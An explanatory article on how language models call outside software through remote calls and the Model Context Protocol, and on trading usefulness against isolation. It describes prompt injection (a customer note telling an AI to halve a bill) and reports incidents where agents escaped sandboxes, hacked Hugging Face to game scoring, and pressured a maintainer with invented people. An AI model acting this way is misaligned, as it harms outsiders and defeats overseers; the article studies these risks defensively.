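# How AI Systems Act on Outside Software Through Remote Procedure Calls and APIs, and Where Safety and Usefulness Conflict

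## What a remote call is and how a language model makes one

A language model is a program that takes text as input and produces more text. It cannot send a payment or look up a bank balance on its own. Another program reads the model's output, picks out any requests in it, and passes them to other software, such as databases, payment services and email systems. Engineers call the model an agent when this program runs it in a loop, so that it can make many requests toward one goal.

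A remote procedure call (RPC), or remote call, is a request from one program to another, usually on another machine, to run a named operation and return the result. Programs made these calls long before language models existed. The program that makes the request is the client, and the program that carries it out is the server. An application programming interface (API) is the published set of operations that a piece of software lets other programs call, with their inputs and outputs. A payment company's API might have one operation to charge a card and another to refund the charge.

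A connection that lets a model issue invoices also lets it issue incorrect ones, so most of the design work is stopping or limiting harmful calls while keeping the useful ones.

### Calls between programs

*Remote Procedure Call* (Nelson, 1981) gave the idea its name. A procedure is a named piece of code that other parts of a program can run, or call, by giving its name and some arguments. Nelson wanted a call to a procedure on another machine to look and behave exactly like a call to a local one, so that programmers could ignore where their programs ran. Three years later, in *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls*, Birrell and Nelson described a working system at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). They built it because writing programs that communicated over a network was so hard that only a small group of specialists did it.

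The system depended on stubs, which are local stand-ins for remote procedures. The calling program makes an ordinary call to the stub, which packs the procedure's name and arguments into a message. A communications package sends the message and resends it if no acknowledgement arrives. On the other machine, a second stub unpacks the message and makes an ordinary local call to the real procedure. The result travels back the same way, the first stub unpacks it, and the caller, which has been waiting, resumes.

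Programmers wrote an interface, mainly a list of procedure names with the types of their arguments and results, and a program called Lupine generated both stubs from it. Language models now work from something similar called a schema, which states in machine-readable form which arguments an operation accepts and their types.

A remote call never behaves exactly like a local one. Nelson got a simple remote call down to 149 microseconds on the faster of two computers, but it still took about 20 times as long as the same local call. Waldo, Wyant and colleagues at Sun Microsystems argued in *A Note on Distributed Computing* (1994) that trying to make remote calls look local was a mistake. They put the gap in speed at four to five orders of magnitude, yet considered delay the least of the problems. The two machines do not share memory, so an address that points to data on one is meaningless on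 the other. Calls from many clients can arrive at once, in an order that nobody controls. Worst of all, the parts fail separately. A server can crash, or the network can drop a message, while the caller keeps running, and the caller cannot tell which happened.

Birrell and Nelson guaranteed only that if a call returned, the procedure had run exactly once. If the call failed, the procedure had run once or not at all, and the caller could not tell which. An agent faces the same problem whenever it loses a reply and has to choose whether to retry. Waldo and colleagues concluded that engineers should keep the difference between local and remote visible at every stage of design.

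A remote call looks most like a local one when a language model makes it. The model receives an operation's name, description and schema, none of which has to reveal whether the code runs on the same machine or on another continent. The 1994 warning therefore applies to the people who write those descriptions and to the program that carries out the calls.

### The loop around the model

A tool is an operation that someone has described to a model so that the model can request it. A tool call is the model's structured request, containing the tool's name and a set of arguments. The host is the program around the model that reads its tool calls, decides whether to run them, and returns the results.

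Suppose a small company asks its assistant to invoice Ames, Boyd and Cole for November's work and email finance a summary. The host offers the assistant three tools. `get_unbilled_work` reads the accounts database, `create_invoice` issues an invoice and sends it to the customer, and `send_email` sends a message. A run is one attempt at the task, from the instruction to the final report. This one needs at least five calls: one to read what the customers owe, three to invoice them, and one to email finance. The last four each have a side effect, which is a lasting change in an outside system.

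The run goes like this.

1. The host sends the model the instruction and the tool descriptions. Here it can already limit what may happen, by leaving tools out. The assistant has no refund tool, so if it produces a call to one anyway, the host has nothing to run. A server can also shorten the list, offering only the tools that the caller's credentials permit.
2. The model produces text that includes a structured request, such as `create_invoice` with Ames as the customer and 1,200 euros as the amount. It may produce all three invoice requests in one reply. Nothing has yet changed in the accounts.
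3. The host parses the request and may check it. Does the tool exist? Do the arguments fit the schema? Is Ames one of the three customers in the instruction, and is the amount below a limit? The host can also hold the request until a person approves it.
4. The host sends the request to the server. On many company networks it passes through a gateway, a program that inspects traffic and can block it.
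5. The server checks the request again and acts on it, or refuses. The specification page Model Context Protocol's *Tools* obliges servers to validate every input, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize what they return.
6. The host receives the result and adds it to the model's text. It can inspect the result first, which matters because outside text may contain instructions that the model then follows.
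7. The model continues from the longer text, with another request or with a final report. The host can compare the report with its own log: if the report lists three invoices, the log should hold three successful calls. It can also cap the number of rounds.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." In the loop for Anthropic's Claude models, each reply includes a stop reason. While that reason is `tool_use`, the application runs the requested tools and sends back the original messages, the model's reply and the results. Any other reason ends the loop, whether the model has finished, reached a length limit or refused. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange. In each round, the model has only the text that the application sends, so if the application drops or garbles a result, the model is in the same position as if the result had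 never arrived.

This division of labour makes safety engineering possible here. A host that rejects invoices above 5,000 euros will do so whether the model misread a decimal point or followed a forged instruction in an email. But the protection depends on the host's checks. If the host runs every request automatically, whatever the model writes happens, even though the model itself executes nothing. And a simple limit on amounts will let through a 1,200-euro invoice to the wrong customer.

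Anthropic runs the loop for web search, web page retrieval, code execution and tool search on its own servers, so the operation is usually over before the application sees that the model requested it. Anthropic's host executes these calls, and the model still only requests them. A company that wants to run its own check before each call has to run the tool itself.

### From text commands to a shared protocol

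In early experiments, the program running the model had to find the calls in running text. ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in October 2022, prompted a model to alternate written reasoning with short commands, such as a Wikipedia search, and the program pasted each result back into the text. Toolformer, which Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta published in February 2023, trained a model to make calls. The model first inserted possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text, and the researchers then trained it on the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict.

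OpenAI made the technique a product feature in June 2023. Developers supplied schemas, and the model returned its calls as data, separate from its prose. According to Kommunicate (2026), a chatbot vendor, OpenAI first called this "function calling" and switched to the name "tools" later that year.

Each host still needed its own connector for each service. With ten hosts and a hundred services, that could mean a thousand connectors. If everyone uses one protocol, each host and each service implements it once, for a total of 110 implementations. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for this purpose. Hosts use it to find and call tools on servers.

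The Model Context Protocol (MCP) spread quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits in July 2026, a fourfold rise within the year, and over 950 servers in Claude's directory. Downloads overstate use because automated build systems repeatedly fetch the same package. A figure from one company is easier to interpret. In the Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026), Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, reported that agents now make nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries there.

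### One request, field by field

Below is a request for a server to issue the first invoice. It uses the 28 July 2026 version of MCP and omits ordinary web headers such as the server's address.

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_invoice

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
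    "name": "create_invoice",
    "arguments": {
      "customer": "Ames",
      "amount": "1200.00",
      "currency": "EUR"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "billing-assistant", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The model wrote only the tool's name and the arguments. The host added everything else.

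| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `POST /mcp`, `Content-Type` | An ordinary web request whose body is in JSON, a common text format for data |
| `MCP-Protocol-Version` | The version of the protocol, copied from the body |
| `Mcp-Method`, `Mcp-Name` | The kind of request and the name of the tool, also copied from the body |
| `jsonrpc` | The version of JSON-RPC, the general format for remote calls on which MCP builds |
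| `id` | A label that the server repeats in its reply, so that the host can match the two |
| `method` | The kind of request: `tools/call` runs a tool, `tools/list` fetches the descriptions |
| `name`, `arguments` | The tool to run and the values to run it with |
| `protocolVersion` | The version of the protocol (required) |
| `clientInfo` | The name and version of the calling program (optional) |
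| `clientCapabilities` | Optional features that the caller supports, here none (the field itself is required) |

The copies in the headers let a gateway route or block a call without reading the body. A company could allow `get_unbilled_work` at any hour and `create_invoice` only during office hours. A caller could otherwise easily evade this rule by naming a harmless tool in the header and a harmful one in the body, so under the draft published in May, servers reject requests in which the two differ (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

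The caller fills in `clientInfo` and nobody verifies it, so it doesn't prove who the caller is. The Model Context Protocol specification's *Overview* (2026) warns against using it for security decisions. The same page requires `protocolVersion` and `clientCapabilities` inside `_meta`. The sample request in the July announcement omits both, so a server that follows the specification would reject it.

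In Birrell and Nelson's system, the caller used a call's identifier to match replies to requests, and the server used it to recognise and discard duplicates. MCP uses its `id` only for matching. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a host that loses the connection before the reply arrives must send the request again with a new `id`, so the server cannot use that field to recognise a repeat.

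A successful reply might look like this:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {"type": "text", "text": "Issued invoice inv_7f3k9q to Ames"}
    ],
    "structuredContent": {"invoice_id": "inv_7f3k9q"},
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

`content` holds text for the model, and `structuredContent` holds the same facts as data that a program can check. A `resultType` of `input_required` means the server needs something more, such as a person's confirmation, before it can finish. If the tool itself fails, for example because a date is in the past, `isError` is true and the host should show the model the error message so it can correct the arguments. Malformed requests and calls to unknown tools produce a different kind of error, which models are less likely to recover from.

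### State without sessions

Until the July 2026 version, a host calling a tool over the web first had to open a session. It sent an `initialize` request, the server answered with a session identifier, and every later request carried that identifier. This tied the host to one copy of the server. Large services run many copies behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them, so operators had to route each session to the right copy or give all the copies a shared store of sessions.

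The new version drops both the opening exchange and the session. Each request contains everything needed to process it, so any copy of the server can answer. Birrell and Nelson made a similar choice in 1984. They expected servers to have many clients and thought it unacceptable to require a resource-intensive handshake or a large record for each one.

Some tasks still need memory between calls. In the specification's shopping basket example, a `create_basket` tool returns an identifier, `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model must include as an argument each time it calls `add_item`. The server stores the basket's contents under that identifier. In the invoicing run, the assistant would use `inv_7f3k9q` in the same way if it later had to correct or cancel Ames's invoice.

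The protocol's maintainers prefer this to hidden sessions because the model can see the identifiers, combine them across tools and pass them from one step to the next. Model Context Protocol reported that the pattern works better in practice, but the announcement gives no measurements. The drawback is that software used to track information that now depends on the model copying a string correctly. The harm from a copying mistake depends on the identifiers. If invoices are numbered consecutively, one wrong digit can bring up another customer's invoice. If the identifiers are long random strings, a mistake almost never matches a real record, so the server returns an error and the model can try again. Neither scheme detects the mistake if the model accurately copies Boyd's identifier when it needed Ames's.

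Identifiers in plain text can also leak, for instance into the email to finance. Model Context Protocol therefore advises servers to check on every call that the caller has permission to use the record the identifier names. If a server cannot authenticate its callers, anyone who has the identifier can use it, so it should be hard to guess and should expire.

Dropping sessions makes single requests easier to inspect, since a gateway or an auditor can read one without reconstructing what came before. But to enforce a rule that covers a whole run, such as "no more than three invoices", the host or the server has to keep its own count.

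### Where a call ends up

Behind the server there may be ordinary software, another AI system, or a person.

A call to `create_invoice` goes to accounting software, which offers a fixed set of operations and returns a reply that the host can compare with a schema. The email to finance goes to a person, and the mail server's reply confirms at most that it accepted the message. The effects depend on the reader, who may close the month's books on a wrong total. Once that person has read the email, no later call can reverse that. The assistant might also pass the summary to a reporting agent at another company, perhaps through a protocol designed for exchanges between agents. That agent has its own tools and credentials, so a single call can set off others that are invisible to the first host.

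All three can look alike in MCP, where each is a `tools/call` request with a name and some arguments. Servers may attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves, but the specification requires hosts to treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Someone at the company therefore has to find out what each tool does when called before the host offers it to the model.

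## Deciding whether to connect the model: what an isolated model can and cannot do

Before the company chooses tools for its assistant, it can ask whether the assistant needs any. An air-gapped model has no network connection, so its output can affect the outside world only through people who read it. For the November invoices, an employee would export the unbilled work to a file, carry it to the isolated machine, and ask the model to draft three invoices and a summary. The employee would then type the invoices into the accounting software and email the summary to finance.

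### What an air gap removes and what it leaves

An air gap mainly prevents side effects. The model can write any number of `create_invoice` requests, but no server receives them, so no customer gets a wrong bill unless a person enters one by hand. The customer records on the machine also cannot leak over a network. Strangers lose their easiest route to the model too. On a connected machine, anyone who can email the company or edit a web page that the assistant reads can attempt prompt injection by planting text in the data for the model to follow as an instruction.

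Giving the model the exported file brings back some of that risk. Suppose Boyd added a note to an order telling any AI system that reads it to halve the bill. The export carries the note across the gap, and if the model follows it, the employee is the only remaining check. The model's output also has to cross back. The employee at least sees a figure they have to type in, but if the output is a script that updates the accounts and they run it unread, it acts with all of their permissions, and the air gap has done little more than delay the action by a few minutes.

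People also use "isolated" for arrangements weaker than an air gap. A chat assistant without tools causes no side effects by itself, but it usually runs in the provider's data centre, so the company has to send its customer records over a network to use it. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer in which an agent can run commands, but its builders may deliberately leave a connection or two open.

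### "Safe, but useless"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case against relying on isolation. They expect AI smarter than people to be catastrophic unless someone first learns to control its goals. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts by granting that confinement is easy. If the computers were buried under a dozen metres of concrete and nobody were allowed near them, the AI would affect nothing. They call such an AI "safe, but useless", because it also wouldn't cure diseases or invent machines.

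An isolated model is of no use until somebody opens a channel to it. Suppose the AI may talk to one person, Alice, and the builders hope to get new technology through her. If the technology is beyond what people could invent alone, Alice will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would then be acting on the world through Alice, and that any channel that can deliver the benefit can also deliver harm. Their argument doesn't depend on the AI deceiving her, though they also believe that a clever enough AI could talk its way past any guard. Yudkowsky once won a bet by playing the AI in a private chat and persuading the person who played its gatekeeper to let it out.

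The argument depends heavily on Alice being unable to check what she builds. That is plausible for a machine no human could have designed, but much less so for three invoices, which the employee can compare with the accounts in a minute or two. Channels also differ in how much harm they can transmit. A person who only copies invoice amounts into accounting software can pass on a wrong amount, which is a nuisance, but not a weapon. Present-day tasks therefore fall at different points between the concrete bunker and Alice, depending on how much less effort it takes to check the output than to produce it.

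### Oracles, tool AI and agents

Philosophers had already studied confined AIs, which they called oracles. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined an oracle as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. It examined various ways of controlling one and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that an oracle might steer its users toward easy questions or try to make the world simpler and easier to predict, and that its owner could misuse even a well-behaved one. One advantage of an oracle is that people can easily check some of its answers. For example, the factors of a very large number are hard to find, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying them together.

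Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. He called this "tool AI", meaning a whole system rather than a single operation that a host offers a model. A tool AI uses its data to calculate which action would do best by some measure, then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely effects and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores the routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent makes the same kind of calculation but also carries out the action. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool AI to trick anybody, because nothing in its instructions rewards it for getting people to follow its recommendations.

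The host determines whether a language model works as a tool AI or an agent. For example, the model works as a tool AI if the host displays its `create_invoice` request to an employee, and as an agent if the host sends the request to the server.

Stuart Armstrong objected that Karnofsky's word "summarise" hid the hard part. A really effective plan would be a long series of commands and emails that no person could judge by reading, so people would judge the summary instead. *Tools versus agents* (2012) considers a system whose designers reward it for summaries that people later agree were good. The system could score well by describing a terrible plan attractively, or by picking a plan that changes people's minds afterwards. Armstrong also pointed out that a plan people would abandon halfway never achieves its goal, so the search favours plans that nobody will want to stop until it is too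 late. Commenters replied that he had assumed an opaque system making vast chains of inference, while Karnofsky had a more transparent and less powerful one in mind. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) adds that an AI is often its owner's best resource, so the best plan may well put the AI in charge of carrying it out.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives a fairly clean answer to part of this problem. Let V be the value of a plan if someone carries it out, and let p be the chance that the person accepts it after reading the message. A system that picks messages to maximise p × V gains by raising p, and so by manipulating the person. If the system instead reports V for each option, it gains nothing by raising p. Drexler argued that giving this second kind of advice doesn't push a system toward manipulating its clients. He conceded that competition may favour products whose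 messages are "perversely appealing", since customers choose what appeals to them.

Drexler argued more broadly that advanced AI could arrive as a collection of bounded services, with agents as just one kind. His example of a service that could exceed human ability and stay safe was translation. On this view, a system can know a great deal about the world and still have a narrow task. He expected companies to feel little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI.

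In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen expected strong pressure to turn tool AIs, which only advise, into agents, which act. He argued that people want to be at their destination, not just to have excellent directions. Keeping a person in the loop also slows the system down. If people account for half the time a process takes, making everything else instantaneous can at most double its speed, and the remaining delay is ruinous in high-frequency trading. He thought agents would also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computations learns more from the same effort. And since an agent can always decline to act and serve as a tool AI, the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

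That last argument compares performance and leaves out how much harm a failure can do. An agent that does better on average can still do much worse on the one run in a thousand when it empties a bank account. Gwern's reply to the Google Maps example is harder to dismiss. Google Maps controls no vehicles, but so many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic the directions were meant to predict.

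In *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019), Steven Byrnes accepted that agents would be more competitive but still defended research on oracles. He argued that society will eventually have to forbid some kinds of AI, and that an auditor might be able to check the rule "output only pixels on a screen". He also hoped that a technical barrier would separate oracles from agents, whereas a rogue employee could turn a restrained agent into an unrestrained one by deleting the restraints. He assumed that the oracles would answer honestly, and he held his view with low confidence. In 2022 he added a note saying that it no longer reflected his thinking.

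The barrier has proved low for language models, because a competent programmer can write a host that forwards the model's requests. Gwern was also right about demand. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page from Yudkowsky and Soares, attributes the labs' work on agents to ordinary business reasons, since their users want agents. Byrnes's rule is still attractive to a single company, which can adopt it without a treaty and check for itself whether a machine has a network cable.

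### What isolation costs

An air gap limits a model's usefulness least when everything the model needs fits in a file and people can check the answer with much less work than it would take to produce. Mathematics suits an air gap well because a mathematician can write a theorem in a formal language and give it to an isolated model. If the model returns a proof in that language, a program can check every step by fixed rules. Nobody has to trust the model or understand the proof, though someone must confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

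One commenter on Armstrong's post proposed an oracle that would receive only axioms and a statement to prove. Its operators would restore it to its original state after each problem so that it could never accumulate knowledge of the outside world. Another commenter replied that such an oracle would be useful only for abstract mathematics. It would need some physics to help with engineering and knowledge of people to help with human affairs, and the commenter thought the danger would start with knowledge of people. The trade-off between usefulness and safety therefore applies to the information a model receives as well as to the actions it can take.

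An isolated model can also work well with long documents. An employee can give it a contract, ask which clauses conflict, and then read those clauses to check the answer. On a classified network, isolation can make a model more useful, because analysts could not send the same reports to a model on the public internet. Such a model may still have tools that search databases inside the network. Isolation limits how far its calls can reach, but any limit on the number of calls has to be set separately.

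An isolated model is poorly suited to office work that involves several pieces of software. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools lists the steps and the user performs them one by one, opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email. Because the model can't see the results, it guesses at what has changed and can misdirect the user for hours. The description is familiar, but Granados offers no measurements and is an executive at WSO2, which sells software for connecting systems.

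Gwern's point about speed shows how the loss arises. If people still spend a share h of a job's original time after a model takes over the rest, the job can go at most 1/h times as fast as before, even if the model is instantaneous. Suppose an employee takes ten minutes to do the invoicing by hand, spending eight on finding the figures, checking them and typing in the results, and two on composing the invoices and the summary. An isolated model saves the two minutes, so the job goes 10/8 = 1.25 times as fast, and exporting and carrying the data may cancel even that gain. If tools fetch the figures and enter the invoices, and the employee spends two minutes checking, the job goes five times as fast. Removing the check removes the last limit on speed, so people who begin by reviewing everything come under pressure to stop.

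People can also keep checking a model's output but do it less carefully over time. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, the humans' own mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games. An employee who has typed in 200 correct invoices from the isolated machine will probably read the next one less carefully.

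### The reader as the route to the world

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers the best measurements of how far text alone can persuade a reader. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the University of Oxford ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems and human persuaders each tried to change people's minds in a text chat. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and debaters from the world championships, with cash prizes of £1,000 for doing well.

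In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved attitudes by 13.9 percentage points relative to a control group. The debaters fell 6.0 points short of that. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written, but the debaters still fell 4.1 points short.

The AI wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the uncoached debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the conditions, the number of such claims closely predicted persuasion, and accurate and inaccurate claims predicted it about equally well. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much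 of what they heard was false.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People chatted with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with a fundraiser from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person and the model about 21 pence more.

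Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who came back, and after about four and a half months the researchers could detect no effect on a new donation. This fading is somewhat reassuring for elections but less so for an air gap, because an employee deciding whether to enter an invoice needs to be persuaded only once.

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to persuade, so their results don't show how often a model would do so uninstructed. Their participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about opinions and charity, with no records to check. An accountant who can look up what Ames owes is in a much stronger position to judge a model's claims. The results do suggest some simple precautions for isolated models, namely keeping the answers short, giving the reader time, and putting the original records next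 to the model's claims. But even a model held to a human's pace was as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

### Isolation that existed only on paper

An air gap protects only if no connection remains. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests in sandboxes that it meant to keep off the internet, and it intended most agents to work alone. The sandboxes were permitted to connect only to an internal service for installing software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents used this service to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

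METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Many had received tasks that couldn't be completed in the intended way, and they looked for a way to make a failed task pass. The agents gained nothing by it. They believed the scoring program checked how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's version didn't.

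People at OpenAI were slow to see what was happening. One team had noticed in late May that agents were messaging each other and accessing the internet when this was forbidden, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant these findings were, and testing resumed. The alert that led to a full investigation came on 19 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and has since been building more isolated sandboxes and further restricting internet access.

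The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem the same month, because it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by a single agent. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

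Models are sometimes connected by accident. Anthropic found four incidents in which its model Claude was told it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. OpenAI reported a similar mistake at Irregular, an outside company that tests OpenAI's models.

The incidents are evidence that capable organisations can wrongly believe they have an air gap. They aren't evidence that a real air gap fails, since none of these systems had one. The rates also don't transfer to ordinary work, because the agents were attempting difficult hacking tasks with some safeguards off, and AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The incidents are still relevant to the invoicing assistant because both connections let agents send things out, though they were opened to let agents bring things in. OpenAI wanted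 agents to be able to install packages, and AISI wanted them to be able to download what they needed for the task.

### A ladder of connection

Most companies will choose something between an air gap and full access. The rungs below are for the invoicing assistant.

| Rung | What the assistant can do | What the company gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | Draft invoices from a file that an employee exports | No call can go wrong, and no records leave over a network | Old figures, typing errors, and an employee who stops checking |
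| Read-only | Call `get_unbilled_work` on the live accounts | Current figures without an export | Planted instructions in what it reads, and data leaving in its queries |
| Writing to a copy | Issue invoices in a duplicate of the accounts | The employee sees the full result before any customer does | A copy that is out of date, or that can still send real email |
| Writing to live systems | Issue the invoices and email finance | The job finishes with nobody waiting | Wrong invoices reach customers, and some effects are permanent |

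The risk of read-only access depends partly on where the queries go, because every read call sends arguments to a server. If the assistant queries the company's own accounts, those arguments stay inside the company. If it searches the web for "Ames insolvency 1,200 euros unpaid", the search provider learns that Ames may be in trouble. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page can also try to make the assistant fetch an address with customer data written into it. The host would treat that request as a read, even though it leaks the customer's data. The company also has to enforce the read-only restriction in the credentials it gives the assistant, because a tool called `get_unbilled_work` might change records despite its name.

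Having the assistant write to a copy of the accounts deals with part of Armstrong's objection to tool AI. The employee doesn't have to rely on the assistant's summary of what it plans to do, because a program can compare the copy with the live accounts and list every difference. If the assistant issued a fourth invoice by mistake, the list will include it even if the summary doesn't. But the copy has to be cut off from outside systems. If it is still linked to the real mail server, it will send real invoices to Ames, Boyd and Cole during the test. The live accounts also keep changing after the copy is made. If Cole pays while the employee is reviewing the list, the invoice in the copy will already be wrong.

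A rough calculation can help with the decision about the top rung, where the assistant writes to the live accounts. Suppose this access saves 4 euros of an employee's time per run, and a wrong invoice costs 200 euros to correct. The access pays for itself if fewer than one run in 50 produces a wrong invoice. Now suppose the assistant could also email the whole customer list to a stranger, at a cost of 50,000 euros. That mistake alone would cancel the saving if it happened once in 12,500 runs, and the company would need a very long trial to learn whether it happens that often. Permission limits can rule out the expensive mistake, and having a person approve each email can make it rarer, though the time spent on approval reduces the 4-euro saving.

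The company can also give each tool a different level of access. It could let `get_unbilled_work` read the live accounts, have `create_invoice` write to a copy until an employee has checked how the copy differs from the live accounts, and leave out `send_email`, so that the employee sends the summary to finance by hand.

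## Choosing the interface and describing each call

Once the company has decided how far each connection should reach, someone has to choose what form the calls take. The accounting system could offer the assistant a short list of fixed operations, or accept any query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The assistant could also write scripts, type commands into a shell (a program that runs other programs by name), or click through the screen as an employee would.

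### From fixed operations to a whole screen

This section measures costs partly in tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word, and providers charge for each one a model reads or writes.

| Interface | What the model writes | What a program can check before anything runs | Cost in tokens and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed functions | `create_invoice` with a customer, an amount and a currency | The operation and every value | A description of every tool, and often another round through the model for each call |
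| Query language | A line of SQL | Whether it reads or writes, and which tables, but usually not which rows | One query can replace dozens of calls, but the model needs a description of the database |
| Code that calls APIs | A script that loops over the customers | Which operations the script mentions, but often not how many times it will run them or with what values | One round for many calls, and long intermediate results can stay out of the model's text |
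| Shell | A command line | The text of the command, but not everything that the programs it starts will do | Short commands for programs that models already know from training |
| Screen | "Click at 412, 630" | That the point is on the screen | Many small actions, usually with a new screenshot for the model to read after each |

Typed functions limit the assistant to actions a developer foresaw. If finance asks which customers have paid late three times since spring and no function covers that, the assistant has to read the invoices one at a time or give up. With SQL access, it could answer the question in one query. A shell lets it run nearly any program on the machine, and screen control works even with old software that has no API.

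The more a single call can express, the less a checker can establish about it in advance. The host can compare a `create_invoice` request with the accounts field by field. But if the assistant means to cancel one of Ames's invoices and writes `UPDATE invoices SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE customer = 'Ames'`, a checker can see from the command only that it changes the invoices table. It has to query the database to find out whether the command would cancel one invoice or ten years of them. A schema doesn't help, because a destructive command can still be valid input. The schema for `execute_sql`, a sample tool in the Model Context Protocol specification, requires `query` to be a string, so a command that deletes every table would pass validation.

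Scripts are even harder to check. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever finish, and Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost any question about what a program computes. A checker can approve the scripts it manages to analyse and refuse the rest, but it will refuse some harmless ones. The host can also check each API call as the script makes it, which keeps much of the benefit of typed functions, but it may find a problem only after earlier calls have taken effect. For example, if a script's fourth invoice breaks a rule, the first three have already been sent.

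A click is specified by only two coordinates, but it belongs at this end of the table because its effect depends on whatever is under the pointer at that moment. If a dialog box opens just before the click, the assistant may press "Send all" instead of "Save".

The wider interfaces can use far fewer tokens. The host re-sends the conversation at every step, so in the *CAREFUL-Bench* tests (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 read about 68 tokens for each one it wrote. A script that makes ten calls in one step saves the model from rereading the conversation nine times. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), three models used 70% to 90% fewer tokens when they wrote scripts instead of separate MCP calls. Success rates rose by 13.4 percentage points for Qwen and 19.3 for Nemotron, while Gemma's gain of 2.5 points was within the margin of error. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared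 scripts with separate calls on 14 models, and 11 did at least as well with scripts. On tasks that needed calls in sequence, scripts had no advantage in short chains but led by 18.8 points in chains of twelve or more.

For workplace agents, *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) found that a plain shell gave the best overall results at the lowest cost. It recommends a shell where the company can isolate whatever the agent runs, and scripts restricted to approved operations where security or compliance rules limit what the agent may do.

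Other comparisons are less clear. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) gave agents the same operations through MCP and through a command line, and found that the interface alone could substantially change their behaviour and cost. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared the same two interfaces on one software task, using seven host programs and five models. The cost ratios ranged from 0.43 to 29, so neither interface was consistently cheaper. However, 12.9% of the money spent on MCP runs produced no completed work, compared with 2.2% on the command line.

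In the same experiments, only six of 21 runs used the attached MCP tools exclusively, a result that matters more for safety. An agent with both a shell and a carefully designed `create_invoice` tool may bypass the tool, so a narrow interface protects the accounts only if the agent can't reach them through a broader one.

The invoicing assistant should probably use SQL with read-only credentials for questions about the accounts, and typed functions for anything that reaches a customer. The worst result of a badly written query would then usually be a wrong answer.

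### A structured request against free use of tools

A narrow interface can also make a model more accurate. Narasimhan tested this in *Less Is More* (April 2026) with Joern, a program that answers questions about source code, such as how a user's input reaches a database. Joern has its own query language, which models have seen little of in training. The study compared three ways of getting from a question in English to an answer:

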